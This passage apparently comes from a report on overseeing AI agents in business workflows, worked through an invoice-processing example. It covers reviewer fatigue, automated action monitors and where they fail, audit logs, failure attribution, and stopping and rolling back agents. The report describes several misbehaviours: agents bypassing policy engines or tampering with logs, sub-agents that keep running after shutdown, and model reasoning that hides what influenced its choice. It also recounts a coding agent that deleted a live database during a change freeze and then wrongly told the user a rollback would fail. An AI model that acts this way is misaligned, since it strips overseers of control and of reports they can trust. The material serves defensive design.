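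*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI. Someone may still have read these pull requests without leaving a record.

### Why a complete log may not explain a decision

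Suppose a clerk has two minutes to decide on the $4,000 payment to Harlow Paper, for which 20 boxes had not arrived. The clerk opens the full log, which contains the email, the agents' instructions, 12 tool calls with their results and the handoffs. If the log is 6,000 words long, the clerk will need about 24 minutes to read it.

Even with enough time, the clerk might not find the error. The intake agent didn't mention the 20 missing boxes, and a log has no entry for something an agent left out. To notice the omission, the clerk would have to compare the email with the handoff. The clerk also won't find a step where an agent decided to overpay, because no agent did. The error built up over several vague handoffs.

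Some causes aren't in this invoice's log. If several invoices together overdraw one order, as in the previous section, the clerk has to compare all their logs. Even with more evidence, the clerk may misread it. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had evidence of the fault in front of them and misinterpreted it.

Instead of reviewing 1,200 separate calls, the invoice company's clerks could use the same 40 hours to review all the calls for 100 invoices. They would have 24 minutes to follow each invoice from email to payment, which would make errors that build up across agents much easier to find. But most of those calls would be harmless, so the company would have to be at least as good at picking suspicious invoices as it is at picking suspicious actions.

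### Ways to make review more effective

Industry practice has moved towards choosing which actions to review by their risk, which the workload calculation supports. Microsoft told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Such rules fail against someone who knows them. If payments below $5,000 need no approval, a forger will send an invoice for $4,900. The company should therefore also review a small random sample of the other actions and keep the exact criteria from suppliers.

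A daily limit on each reviewer's workload addresses fatigue directly, but it is expensive. Seven reviewers sharing 1,200 actions a day handle about 170 each. With a limit of 50, the company would need 24 reviewers or would have to cut the queue to 350 actions. The limit of 50 comes from Anthropic's coding test and may be wrong for invoices, so the company would have to find its own. Once reviewers reach the limit, the remaining actions must wait, because approving them automatically would give an attacker a reason to flood the queue.

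The company can find that limit with seeded errors. It plants an invoice with a known fault in the ordinary queue, ensures the payment can't go out whatever the reviewer decides, and records the decision. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, their true detection rate for such faults is probably between 67% and 89%. Comparing results from the start and end of a shift shows how quickly attention declines.

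IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. These figures are easy to collect but give limited evidence of how well reviewers catch harmful actions. If 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer overrides only 1% of them, which is close to the rate of a reviewer who approves everything without looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that a falling override rate can still be an early sign of fatigue.

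Seeded errors also have limits. A clerk can catch an extra zero on an invoice by paying attention, but has to understand the case to notice that an invoice uses last year's contract price. A company that plants only obvious errors will overestimate its reviewers, and no test covers a fault that nobody thought to plant. The company should also count how many good invoices its reviewers refuse, since a nervous reviewer can score well by rejecting everything doubtful.

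Better displays can make it more realistic for a reviewer to decide in two minutes. For the Harlow payment, the screen should show 100 boxes billed, 80 delivered and $4,000 requested, with links to the documents. Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the company's records, because an agent's own summary could repeat its error. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attackers to use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias. Software that can detect this mismatch can also block the payment without a person, so displays are most useful where the comparison needs judgement, such as deciding whether a replacement product meets the terms of the order.

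What people are asked to approve may matter as much as the layout of the request. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one command. It doesn't measure safety, because users may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop the work without penalty. If the company judges clerks by how many invoices they clear, each refusal counts against them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody review output from which they benefit, so a purchasing manager who wants a supplier paid quickly shouldn't approve the payment. A ten-minute stop would delay about 42 invoices, and the head of accounts payable should accept that delay in advance. The company can test this authority by running a drill and checking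 whether anyone has ever used it. The authority helps only if the reviewer notices the problem.

Finally, the company can keep some tasks for people so that they can still judge the agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. The invoice company might have clerks process 20 invoices a day without seeing the agents' results. At ten minutes each, this takes over three hours, but it also gives the company independent results to compare with the agents'. This is a sensible precaution, though the experiments concern learning a new skill and don't show how much practice people need to maintain one they already have.

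### A second model as the reviewer

A model can check every action without fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its rate stayed the same regardless of session length. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This second comparison is much weaker evidence than the first because a model graded the sessions and users had chosen which kind of approval to use.

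The check does less well on harder cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

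If these rates applied to the invoice workflow, a model that checked all 24,000 actions would miss about four of the 23.4 harmful ones, while human review of the selected 5% would miss 13.8. The model would also stop 96 harmless actions a day, which a clerk could clear in just over three hours. But the rates come from coding, where dangerous actions are often easy to recognise, such as a command that deletes a database. They may not hold for invoices, where a payment of $4,000 instead of $3,200 looks like any other payment.

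The design of the check makes this harder to fix. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checking model so that they can't influence it. It also hides documents and tool results, because they may contain malicious instructions. The model judges the proposed action against the user's request. An invoice checker built this way could not detect that only 80 boxes had arrived. If the company let it read the email and the delivery entry, it could find the mismatch, but it would be exposed to any malicious instructions in the supplier's text and might misread the smudged scan as the intake agent did.

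Models often share errors, as the previous section showed, so a second model from the same company is the weakest choice. Adding a person doesn't necessarily catch what the automated check misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. Both missed the other 110, or about one in ten.

The invoice company should first have ordinary software compare amounts, quantities and bank details. A model can then screen the remaining cases and pass suspicious ones to people. At the rates above, a clerk would see about 115 cases a day, about 19 of them harmful, which is a far better use of attention than 12 in 1,200. Anthropic calls its check "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

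### Does mandatory review mainly shift the blame?

When a bad payment gets through, the log contains the name of the clerk who approved it. The clerk didn't choose the agents, the number of cases or the two minutes allowed for each. But the company can say that a person checked the payment, and the vendor can say that the company was responsible. On this view, a rule that a person must approve every important action gives the organisation someone to blame and does little to prevent harm.

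Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. This position suits its business, because it sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, but the evidence gives the position considerable support. In some tests, people miss most planted errors, often while feeling confident, and they seem to do worse as the number of requests grows.

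But besides putting a name in the log, a required approval forces the company to build a point where the payment can't proceed by itself, and even mediocre reviewers stop some harm there. Without a requirement, busy organisations tend to drop the check. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with the volume partly by routing code around human review. The finding by Mosier and colleagues also suggests that people check more carefully when they are held responsible, although a clerk with 170 cases a day has little time to do so.

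Bodkin and colleagues agree that approval without understanding is meaningless, but want a stricter requirement. Under their proposal for AI laboratories, independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. At the invoice company, an auditor could pick ten paid invoices a month and ask the clerk who approved them why each payment was correct. This tests understanding better than a signature does, but it takes time and happens after the invoices have been paid.

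Whether a review requirement protects anyone depends on the reviewers' workload, the information on their screens, their power to refuse and the share of errors they catch. The organisation controls and can measure all of these, and the people who control them should be responsible for the results. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch 14% of bad payments and the head of accounts payable keeps the workflow running unchanged, the next bad payment that gets through is mainly that manager's fault, even though a clerk approved it.

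## Logging and auditing what agents did

Before the company can decide who is responsible for a bad payment, it has to find out how the payment happened. A supplier may not complain for weeks. By then the ledger has changed, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the company probably can't recover anything it didn't record at the time.

### What a useful record holds

A useful record lets someone who wasn't involved work out who acted, on whose authority, with what information and with what result. Suppose the company pays Harlow Paper $4,000 when only 80 of the 100 boxes have arrived, and the other 20 never come. The company asks for $800 back. Harlow replies that its email had said those boxes would follow later. The record of the payment agent's last tool call might contain this:

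| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task identifier | INV-20417 |
| Time | 10:42:07 |
| Agent and version | Payment agent, configuration 14, with the exact model version |
| Principal | Head of accounts payable, under standing authority |
| Task | Pay Harlow Paper's invoice for order 4418 |
| Data read | Payment queue (no duplicate found); handoff from the matching agent |
| Tool call and parameters | Queue payment: Harlow Paper, $4,000, account from the supplier record |
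| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 9: the amount equals the order and is below $5,000 |
| Approval | None required for this call |
| Result | Payment P-8831 is in the queue |
| Handoff | To the person who releases the queue: "Harlow Paper, $4,000" |

This record already reveals one fault: rule 9 compares the payment with the order and ignores the delivery. To find out where the $4,000 came from, an investigator works backwards through the other records with the same task identifier:

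1. The payment agent took the amount from the matching agent's handoff, which mentioned a "part delivery on file".
2. The matching agent had opened the delivery entry, which gave 80 boxes, but left that number out of its handoff.
3. The intake agent had read Harlow's email, including the sentence about the 20 boxes, and left that out too.

Harlow did give notice, and the company overpaid because of its own workflow. The company can still claim the boxes or the $800, but it has no grounds for accusing Harlow of hiding the shortfall. It also knows that it needs to fix the handoff form and rule 9.

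The second step works only if the log includes either the number the matching agent saw or the version of the delivery entry it read. If the log shows only that the agent opened the delivery entry, and someone has since edited that entry, the investigator will see the new number.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used a similar list of fields to study failed runs: the task, the agents' configuration, the full input and output of each step, and every tool call with its arguments, result and status. Their list is for developers who repair software, so it omits the principal, the policy decision and the approval, which a company also needs if it has to answer a supplier or a regulator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also have organisations log changes to agents' identities and privileges, and what agents read from and write to memory.

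### Joining records from separate systems

The mail server, ledger, policy engine and payment queue each keep their own log. To connect these logs, the orchestrator creates a task identifier, such as INV-20417, when an invoice arrives and attaches it to every handoff and tool call. Each system copies the identifier into its log, so searching for it returns the log entries for the whole case.

An older ledger may have no field for the identifier. If it records only a time and the account name "finance automation", the investigator has to match entries by time. The workflow makes two ledger calls per invoice, or 4,000 a day, about one every seven seconds. If the two systems' clocks can differ by up to 30 seconds either way, about eight ledger calls could belong to the case. The payment agent can put the invoice number in the text of each entry it writes. Reads leave no entry, so a gateway in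 front of the ledger has to record them along with the identifier.

When an agent uses a vendor's tool, the company can log what it sent and what came back, but not what the tool did in between, such as passing the data to another service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring. They also describe a payment workflow in which several agents each make part of a decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused an error. The company should buy a tool only if the vendor agrees to return the company's identifier and give it access to the vendor's logs.

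OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for such records. Each trace has an ID, and each operation within it (a "span") has its own ID and the ID of the operation that started it. An investigator can use these to rebuild the tree of calls from the orchestrator down to a database query. The project has added conventions for generative AI, with standard names for invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool.

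In 2025 OpenTelemetry still classed these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. Recording the text of prompts and answers was optional. A buyer should ask which version a product follows and whether it records that text. The company will probably have to add its own fields for policy decisions and approvals.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. It can fail because the decisive step is hard to find in a long log, because the record is incomplete, or because no single step was decisive.

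In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive error in a failed run. They defined this as the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and calculation.

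Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the cases, or 27 minutes per case. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. At that pace, explaining the 118 wrong invoices a day from the illustrative chain of three agents would take 54 hours, which makes automating the work appealing.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step after another until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The paper's two headline figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was best at naming the agent that made the error, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step was best at naming the step, with an average of 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the right step in about 12% of cases. On the longest logs, of 93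 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The table gives the share of cases in which each found the exact step:

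| Model and method | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, best method for each length | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| Jev, whole log at once | 24.1% | 50.0% |
| Jev with BLADE | 31.0% | 54.0% |

The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test on only 28 long logs and 63 short ones, about half the benchmark. If so, the two Claude models differ by a single case on the long logs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs, so these tools are considerably better at narrowing the search than at completing it.

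BLADE checks handoffs between steps. For each step, it estimates which earlier steps that step relied on, selects up to two of them, and classifies whether the later step used the information faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The model then judges the whole log with these findings attached. In one of the benchmark's cases, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the origin of the wrong answer leads back to the program, even though its result was correct.

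This check adds 7 percentage points on long logs and 4 on short ones, so most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from better models. Guo and colleagues estimate that the check costs about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs they examined. Most of those runs contained errors planted by researchers, which were far easier to find than natural ones. In runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system built by Microsoft, BLADE found 81% of the planted errors but only 31% of the natural ones. A company that tests an attribution tool only on planted errors will therefore overestimate how well it works.

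*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the log correctly identifies the step that caused a failure 50.0% of the time and the agent responsible 72.3% of the time. An invoice takes about 12 calls, so the results for short logs, which average about nine steps, are more relevant here. A tool that is right half the time doesn't show which of its answers are correct, so a clerk still has to check each one against the documents.

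The same tools are more reliable across many cases than in a single one. In the 2025 study, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the long logs, even though they usually got the step wrong. The invoice company could use them to decide which agent to improve first, and leave individual disputes to people.

### When the log leaves out what the agent received

Many logs contain what agents wrote but not what they were given. Chen and colleagues went through the 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected and judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of them from such logs. They then built their own collection of 220 failures with complete records and removed parts of the records to see what difference it made. These are the results for a method in which an agent searches the trace:

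| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%", which is a relative gain, from about 17% to 30%. The inputs matter most for finding the step that went wrong. In the Harlow case, the matching agent's handoff looks careful until the investigator sees that the agent's input included the number 80.

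### When no single step was decisive

Experts often disagree about the cause of a failure even with a complete record. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they judged to have contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. One specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another considers it acceptable to start with a calculation.

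A tool that names a single cause can hide real disagreement, as In and colleagues argue. But they go too far in concluding that models only appeared to be bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted one answer. Their own test scores how well a model ranks the steps that experts marked, which is easier than finding the exact step. On long logs the best single model scored 0.44, where random ranking gets 0.13 and perfect agreement gets 1.

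Researchers don't agree on the definition either. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the intake agent caused the Harlow overpayment if mentioning the missing boxes would have prevented it, because its omission came first. Chen and colleagues place the failure at the point where an agent responsible for catching a mistake doesn't catch it. Under their rule, the matching agent is at fault, because its job is to compare the invoice with the delivery. Anyone using an attribution tool needs to know which rule it applies.

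Sometimes steps are wrong only in combination. Kaptein and colleagues make this point about the two agents on either side of an information barrier, and it also applies to the three Harlow invoices that together overdraw one order. Each invoice has its own task identifier, so the investigator has to search by order number to find all three.

One way to study shared causes is to rerun the case with a step changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a system that reruns a step many times and measures how often the outcome changes. For steps that interact, it uses the Shapley value, which averages each correction's contribution over every possible order of making the corrections. If correcting either the intake agent's handoff or the matching agent's would have prevented the overpayment, each handoff gets half the responsibility. The validation used invented cases with known causes, so it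 is not yet clear how well the method works on real ones.

It makes sense for the invoice company's investigation to list everything that contributed. In the Harlow case, the list would include two handoffs and a rule, and the company can fix all three without determining which was decisive.

### Keeping the logs usable and trustworthy

If each of 24,000 daily calls stores 100 kilobytes of input, the log grows by 2.4 gigabytes a day, or 600 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Storage costs are modest, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that much of this material is repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to search. The company can store each document once and put a reference to it in the record. It could also delete records of routine reads early, but it might then lose the one that shows how a price leaked.

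Because an agent may take a different path each time it runs, the organisation should save the model version, settings, inputs and tool results. If an agent makes an overpayment, for example, the organisation can then replay the case with the stored tool results and without access to the bank's systems. If 6 of 20 replays produce the same overpayment, the fault is recurring. Replays cannot establish why the overpayment happened on that particular day, and they become impossible once the vendor withdraws the model.

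**Sensitive data** ends up in the log because the agents read it. Anyone who can search the log could then see every supplier's prices without access to any contract. The company can mask account numbers, restrict who may open the stored inputs and give each copy a deletion date. However, masking removes part of the inputs, and results from Chen and colleagues suggest that removing inputs makes failures much harder to explain. A reasonable compromise is to keep the inputs encrypted for a fixed period and require a second person's approval to open them.

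An agent may also damage the logs, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. The gateway or the policy engine writes the records instead. It can make later changes detectable by adding a short code to each record, calculated from that record and the previous code, so that altering one record invalidates the codes from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes, so the company should store the latest one with an outside party each day.

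Such a chain protects only the records the gateway wrote. It can't reveal an action that bypassed the gateway or correct a false statement an agent made in a handoff. The agencies therefore suggest using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. Logs can also carry an attack. A supplier's malicious email remains in the stored inputs, and a model searching them for the cause of a failure will read it.

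Giving agents separate identities keeps their new actions from being logged under a clerk's name. For older log entries, an investigator can check which computer the calls came from and how fast they were made, since no clerk opens 50 records a minute. But an agent working slowly on the clerk's own computer looks just like the clerk in the log, so the company shouldn't discipline anyone based on such a log.

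### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace may include it. The payment agent might have written, "The amount matches the order, so pay in full." The investigator could check this statement, and it would explain the Harlow error fairly well. But it wouldn't prove that the agent would have acted differently if the amounts had not matched.

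For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases. The model is now old, and the share may differ for newer ones.

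Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between the information in a model's internal activity and the information in its answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small models that were looking for the failed step in a log. For one model with seven billion parameters, the best prompting method found the step in 14% of short logs, while a probe found it in 48%. Some of this difference may come from training the probes on labelled failures. The models were also diagnosing another system's run, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how models explain their own actions.

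An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker. If the head of accounts payable asks the payment agent in May why it overpaid in March, the model will have no memory of the run and will write a plausible account from whatever log it gets.

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason by changing the data it refers to. If the matching agent wrote that it had taken the delivery into account, the investigator can replay the case several times with 100 boxes in the delivery entry, and then with 10. If the handoff is the same each time, the delivery probably played no part. For routine monitoring, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest flagging cases where an agent's stated intentions differ from its observed behaviour. In those cases, the company should trust the tool calls recorded by software outside the agent over the agent's stated intentions.

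### What an auditor can test

An auditor checks whether the company's controls work as described. An internal auditor knows the systems but answers to the company's management. An outside auditor is more independent, although the company pays the fee. Both can run the same tests.

The first check is to compare the register with the agents actually running. The auditor takes the list of identities that obtained tokens in the past 30 days and looks for any missing from the register. Agents that use an employee's login won't appear on that list, so the auditor should also look through payments to AI vendors.

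An auditor can compare an agent's permissions with its use of them just as mechanically. If the matching agent is allowed to read six kinds of record but has opened only four in 90 days, the auditor asks why it has access to the other two. There may be a good reason, such as a report that the company prepares once a year.

The auditor should draw the sample of payments from the bank statement, because a sample of the organisation's own records would miss any payment they omit. The auditor then traces each payment back to the invoice, the order and the delivery, and counts how many have a complete chain. If 60 randomly chosen payments contain no fault, the 3/n rule puts the fault rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Checking them takes 24 hours at 24 minutes each. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 payments without finding a fault, which would take 1,200 hours, so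 an audit small enough to be practical can identify a badly run workflow but not confirm that a workflow has a very low fault rate.

The auditor can measure how well human reviewers catch faults by planting some without telling the head of accounts payable. The logs can be tested in a similar way. The auditor sends a test invoice through the workflow, checks that every system recorded it, and then uses an agent's credentials to try to delete one of the entries.

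### Certification

A company that buys an agent usually can't run these tests on the vendor's systems, so it may ask for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certified vendor can still sell an agent that makes mistakes, because the certificate applies to the vendor's management system rather than the agent itself.

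The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for agents themselves. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the vendor's controls with technical tests in which outsiders try to make the agent fail. The link with insurance creates conflicting incentives, because an insurer loses money if certified agents cause claims but gains customers by certifying them.

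To show that such a scheme works, someone independent would have to compare incidents or insurance claims among certified agents with those among similar uncertified agents. A buyer should ask for those figures, the test report, the model version the auditors tested and a list of the tools the agent had at the time. If the vendor tested its payment agent without an email tool and the invoice company then adds one, the certificate no longer describes the agent the company is running.

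## Stopping agents and reversing their changes

An audit can prevent future bad payments, but if an agent is still making them, the company has to stop it and correct the changes it has already made. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a faulty update at 10:00 makes the payment agent queue every payment twice. If the agent processes 250 invoices an hour, the queue will hold 50 duplicates by 10:12.

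### The order of a stop

1. Monitoring software detects at 10:12 that the queue holds more payments than there are approved invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring that can pause an agent as well as send an alert. If the alert waits ten minutes for a clerk to read it, the agent adds about 42 more duplicates.
2. The policy engine refuses all new tool calls. This works whether or not the agents cooperate, whereas an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop.
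3. The authorisation server revokes the agents' tokens, in case an agent has a route that bypasses the policy engine. Staff also replace any long-lived keys that the agents could have found in files.
4. Staff shut down the orchestrator and then every sub-agent. In the opposite order, the orchestrator might start replacements for the sub-agents it had lost.
5. Requests that the agents sent before the pause may still take effect. Staff look up each one in the ledger, the supplier record or the queue, and then finish or reverse the work on that invoice.
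6. Staff keep copies of the agents' inputs, memory and configuration, and of the queue with the duplicates still in it.

Preserving evidence comes last, but it has to begin before step 4 because some of an agent's working text may exist only while the agent is running. This is a good reason to pause agents before shutting them down.

Stopping every agent also delays valid invoices. The agencies suggest designing systems so that parts keep working when something fails. Here, the intake and matching agents could continue while payments are paused, but only if the company is sure that the fault lies in the payment agent. The agencies also tell organisations to test their response procedures. In a drill, the company can measure the time from the first duplicate to the last blocked call, because each extra minute means about four more bad payments.

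### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

Shutting down the orchestrator ends only one program. Its sub-agents may be separate programs, perhaps on other machines, with their own tokens and already assigned work. Reid and colleagues warn that such orphaned agents can keep running without anyone knowing.

One proposed way to stop sub-agents is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it on to the sub-agents it started. A crashed orchestrator can't do this, so the organisation should keep a list of which agent started which, and have ordinary software send the signal to all of them.

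Time limits stop any agent that the signal doesn't reach. As with token lifetimes, a shorter limit means fewer bad payments. But it could interrupt legitimate long tasks, so the software should keep renewing the limit while the orchestrator is running. Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on the number of sub-agents, their request rate and their use of computing resources. The invoice company has only three sub-agents, all configured in advance, so it can easily keep track of them. These additional limits matter more where agents create other agents during a task.

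### Which changes the company can take back

Some of an agent's writes can be undone. Others need a compensating action, which offsets the effect without erasing the original write. The rest can't be reversed either way.

| Write | Can the company take it back? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a supplier's balance | Yes | Reverse the change |
| Payment still in the queue | Yes | Remove it |
| Ledger entry | By compensation | Add an opposite entry |
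| Payment that the bank has sent | By compensation, if the supplier cooperates | Ask for a refund |
| Email to a supplier | No | Send a correction, which the supplier may read too late |

Restoring an old value to undo a mistake can also erase correct changes made since. Suppose a company owes Harlow Paper $10,000, and a mistaken payment entry of $4,000 reduces the recorded balance to $6,000. A correct payment of $1,000 then reduces it to $5,000. If a clerk restores the old balance of $10,000, the record loses the correct payment too. The clerk should instead add back $4,000, which gives $9,000.

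*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions in a similar way to decide when each one takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately because the software can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. The software holds back the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the unsent email.

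### A payment that half succeeds

Suppose the agents handle Harlow Paper's invoice correctly and the company owes $3,200. The payment agent updates the ledger and queues the payment, but gets an error when it tries to update the supplier record. That record still shows $3,200 as owed, so a clerk or another agent who relies on it may pay Harlow again.

If the agent tries again, it may subtract the $3,200 twice, because the supplier record may have saved the first change and only the confirmation got lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 business workflows with two small open models. Without faults, the models completed 83.5% of runs. When the researchers dropped the confirmation of a successful action, the models recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In further tests,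 commercial models were also much better at completing tasks than at recovering from faults.

**Repeat-safe requests** solve this problem. The agent attaches a unique key to the request, such as "INV-20417, balance", and the supplier record ignores a second request with the same key. In UndoBench, such keys raised recovery from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. But the receiving system has to support the keys, which was the case in only three of the 12 workflows. Across all 12, 45% of trials with keys still produced duplicates.

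Staged writes prevent some half-finished payments. Each system first saves a draft, and software makes the drafts final only when all three exist. If the supplier record can't save its draft, the software discards the other two. But a connection can still fail while the software is making the drafts final one by one. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no outside software can rule this out unless the systems support a shared procedure for committing changes. The company should therefore make the payment final last. A failure just before that step would leave Harlow unpaid, which is easier to correct than paying Harlow twice.

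A checkpoint is a saved record of progress, such as "ledger updated, payment queued, balance pending", that lets the agent continue with the balance after a crash. But a checkpoint restores only the workflow's own state, so if the last one dates from before the payment, the agent may queue the payment again. Keys that identify repeated requests don't fully solve this. Sah and colleagues found that they failed when a fault interrupted a change with several parts. The software also has to check what each system contains before it continues.

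If the balance still won't save, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) gives a sensible order for recovery. Its software retries temporary errors, then prompts the model for another way to complete the step, and only then undoes the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others. For Harlow, that means removing the payment before reversing the ledger entry, so that the queue never contains a payment without a matching entry. The invoice company should not let the model look for another way, because an agent that works around an error in a payment system may cause a worse one.

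Reversing the ledger entry doesn't reverse what other agents did because of it. Suppose Harlow resends its invoice at 10:20, and the matching agent finds the ledger entry and rejects the copy as already paid. At 10:40 the company removes the payment and reverses the entry, which leaves Harlow with neither a payment nor an open invoice.

To find such cases, the company needs a log of who read the entry while it was wrong. The agents make about 1,125 reads in half an hour, but searching the log for Harlow would narrow these to a handful. A clerk could then reopen the decisions that relied on the entry. Atomix automates part of this by recording what each task reads and aborting an unfinished task if that data has since changed. Atomix can't take back anything that has already left the company, such as an email telling Harlow that its invoice was a duplicate.

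### How well undo systems work

Until recently, researchers had hardly tested recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that 27 dealt with rollback and none measured how well it worked. Several later experiments have measured this.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, giving each tool call a 30% chance of failing. They counted a task as a success only if it left no duplicates or other unwanted changes. Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks. A simpler method that replays from checkpoints succeeded in 16, a statistically indistinguishable result, and the other methods succeeded in 0% to 7%. The 30% failure rate for tool calls was deliberately extreme, so a company shouldn't expect 43% of its own tasks to fail, as they did with Atomix here.

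The difference between Atomix and checkpoints became clear when the software had to stop 500 messages that should not go out:

| Method | Messages that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Replay from checkpoints | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with messages wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 valid messages in a matching test. Two older methods did equally well on both measures but needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row matters most to a company, because the protection depends on someone classifying every action correctly. As with a policy engine, an agent can also bypass Atomix if it has another route to a tool.

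Reversing changes can be very fast. In *Cordon* (2026), the rollback itself took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, and most of the recovery time was spent running the failed step and checking that the task could continue. Some of Cordon's modes used 23.6% to 28.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for, because they stopped unsafe runs early. Cordon was slower mainly on jobs that deleted many items and then had to restore them.

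*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways to continue after a tool failure. When the failure came late, returning to the start of the interrupted turn completed 27 of 30 goals and used about 20% less energy per success than restarting the whole task. The two approaches did not clearly differ after early failures, because little work had been lost.

Before an agent makes a change, *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would reverse it and shows them to whoever has to approve it, though the tested version didn't simulate the change's full result. A clerk at the invoice company might see "remove from the queue before 17:00; after that, request a refund". The clerk could then tell which approvals need the most care.

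### Documented cases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin. Tom's Hardware reports that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked after all.

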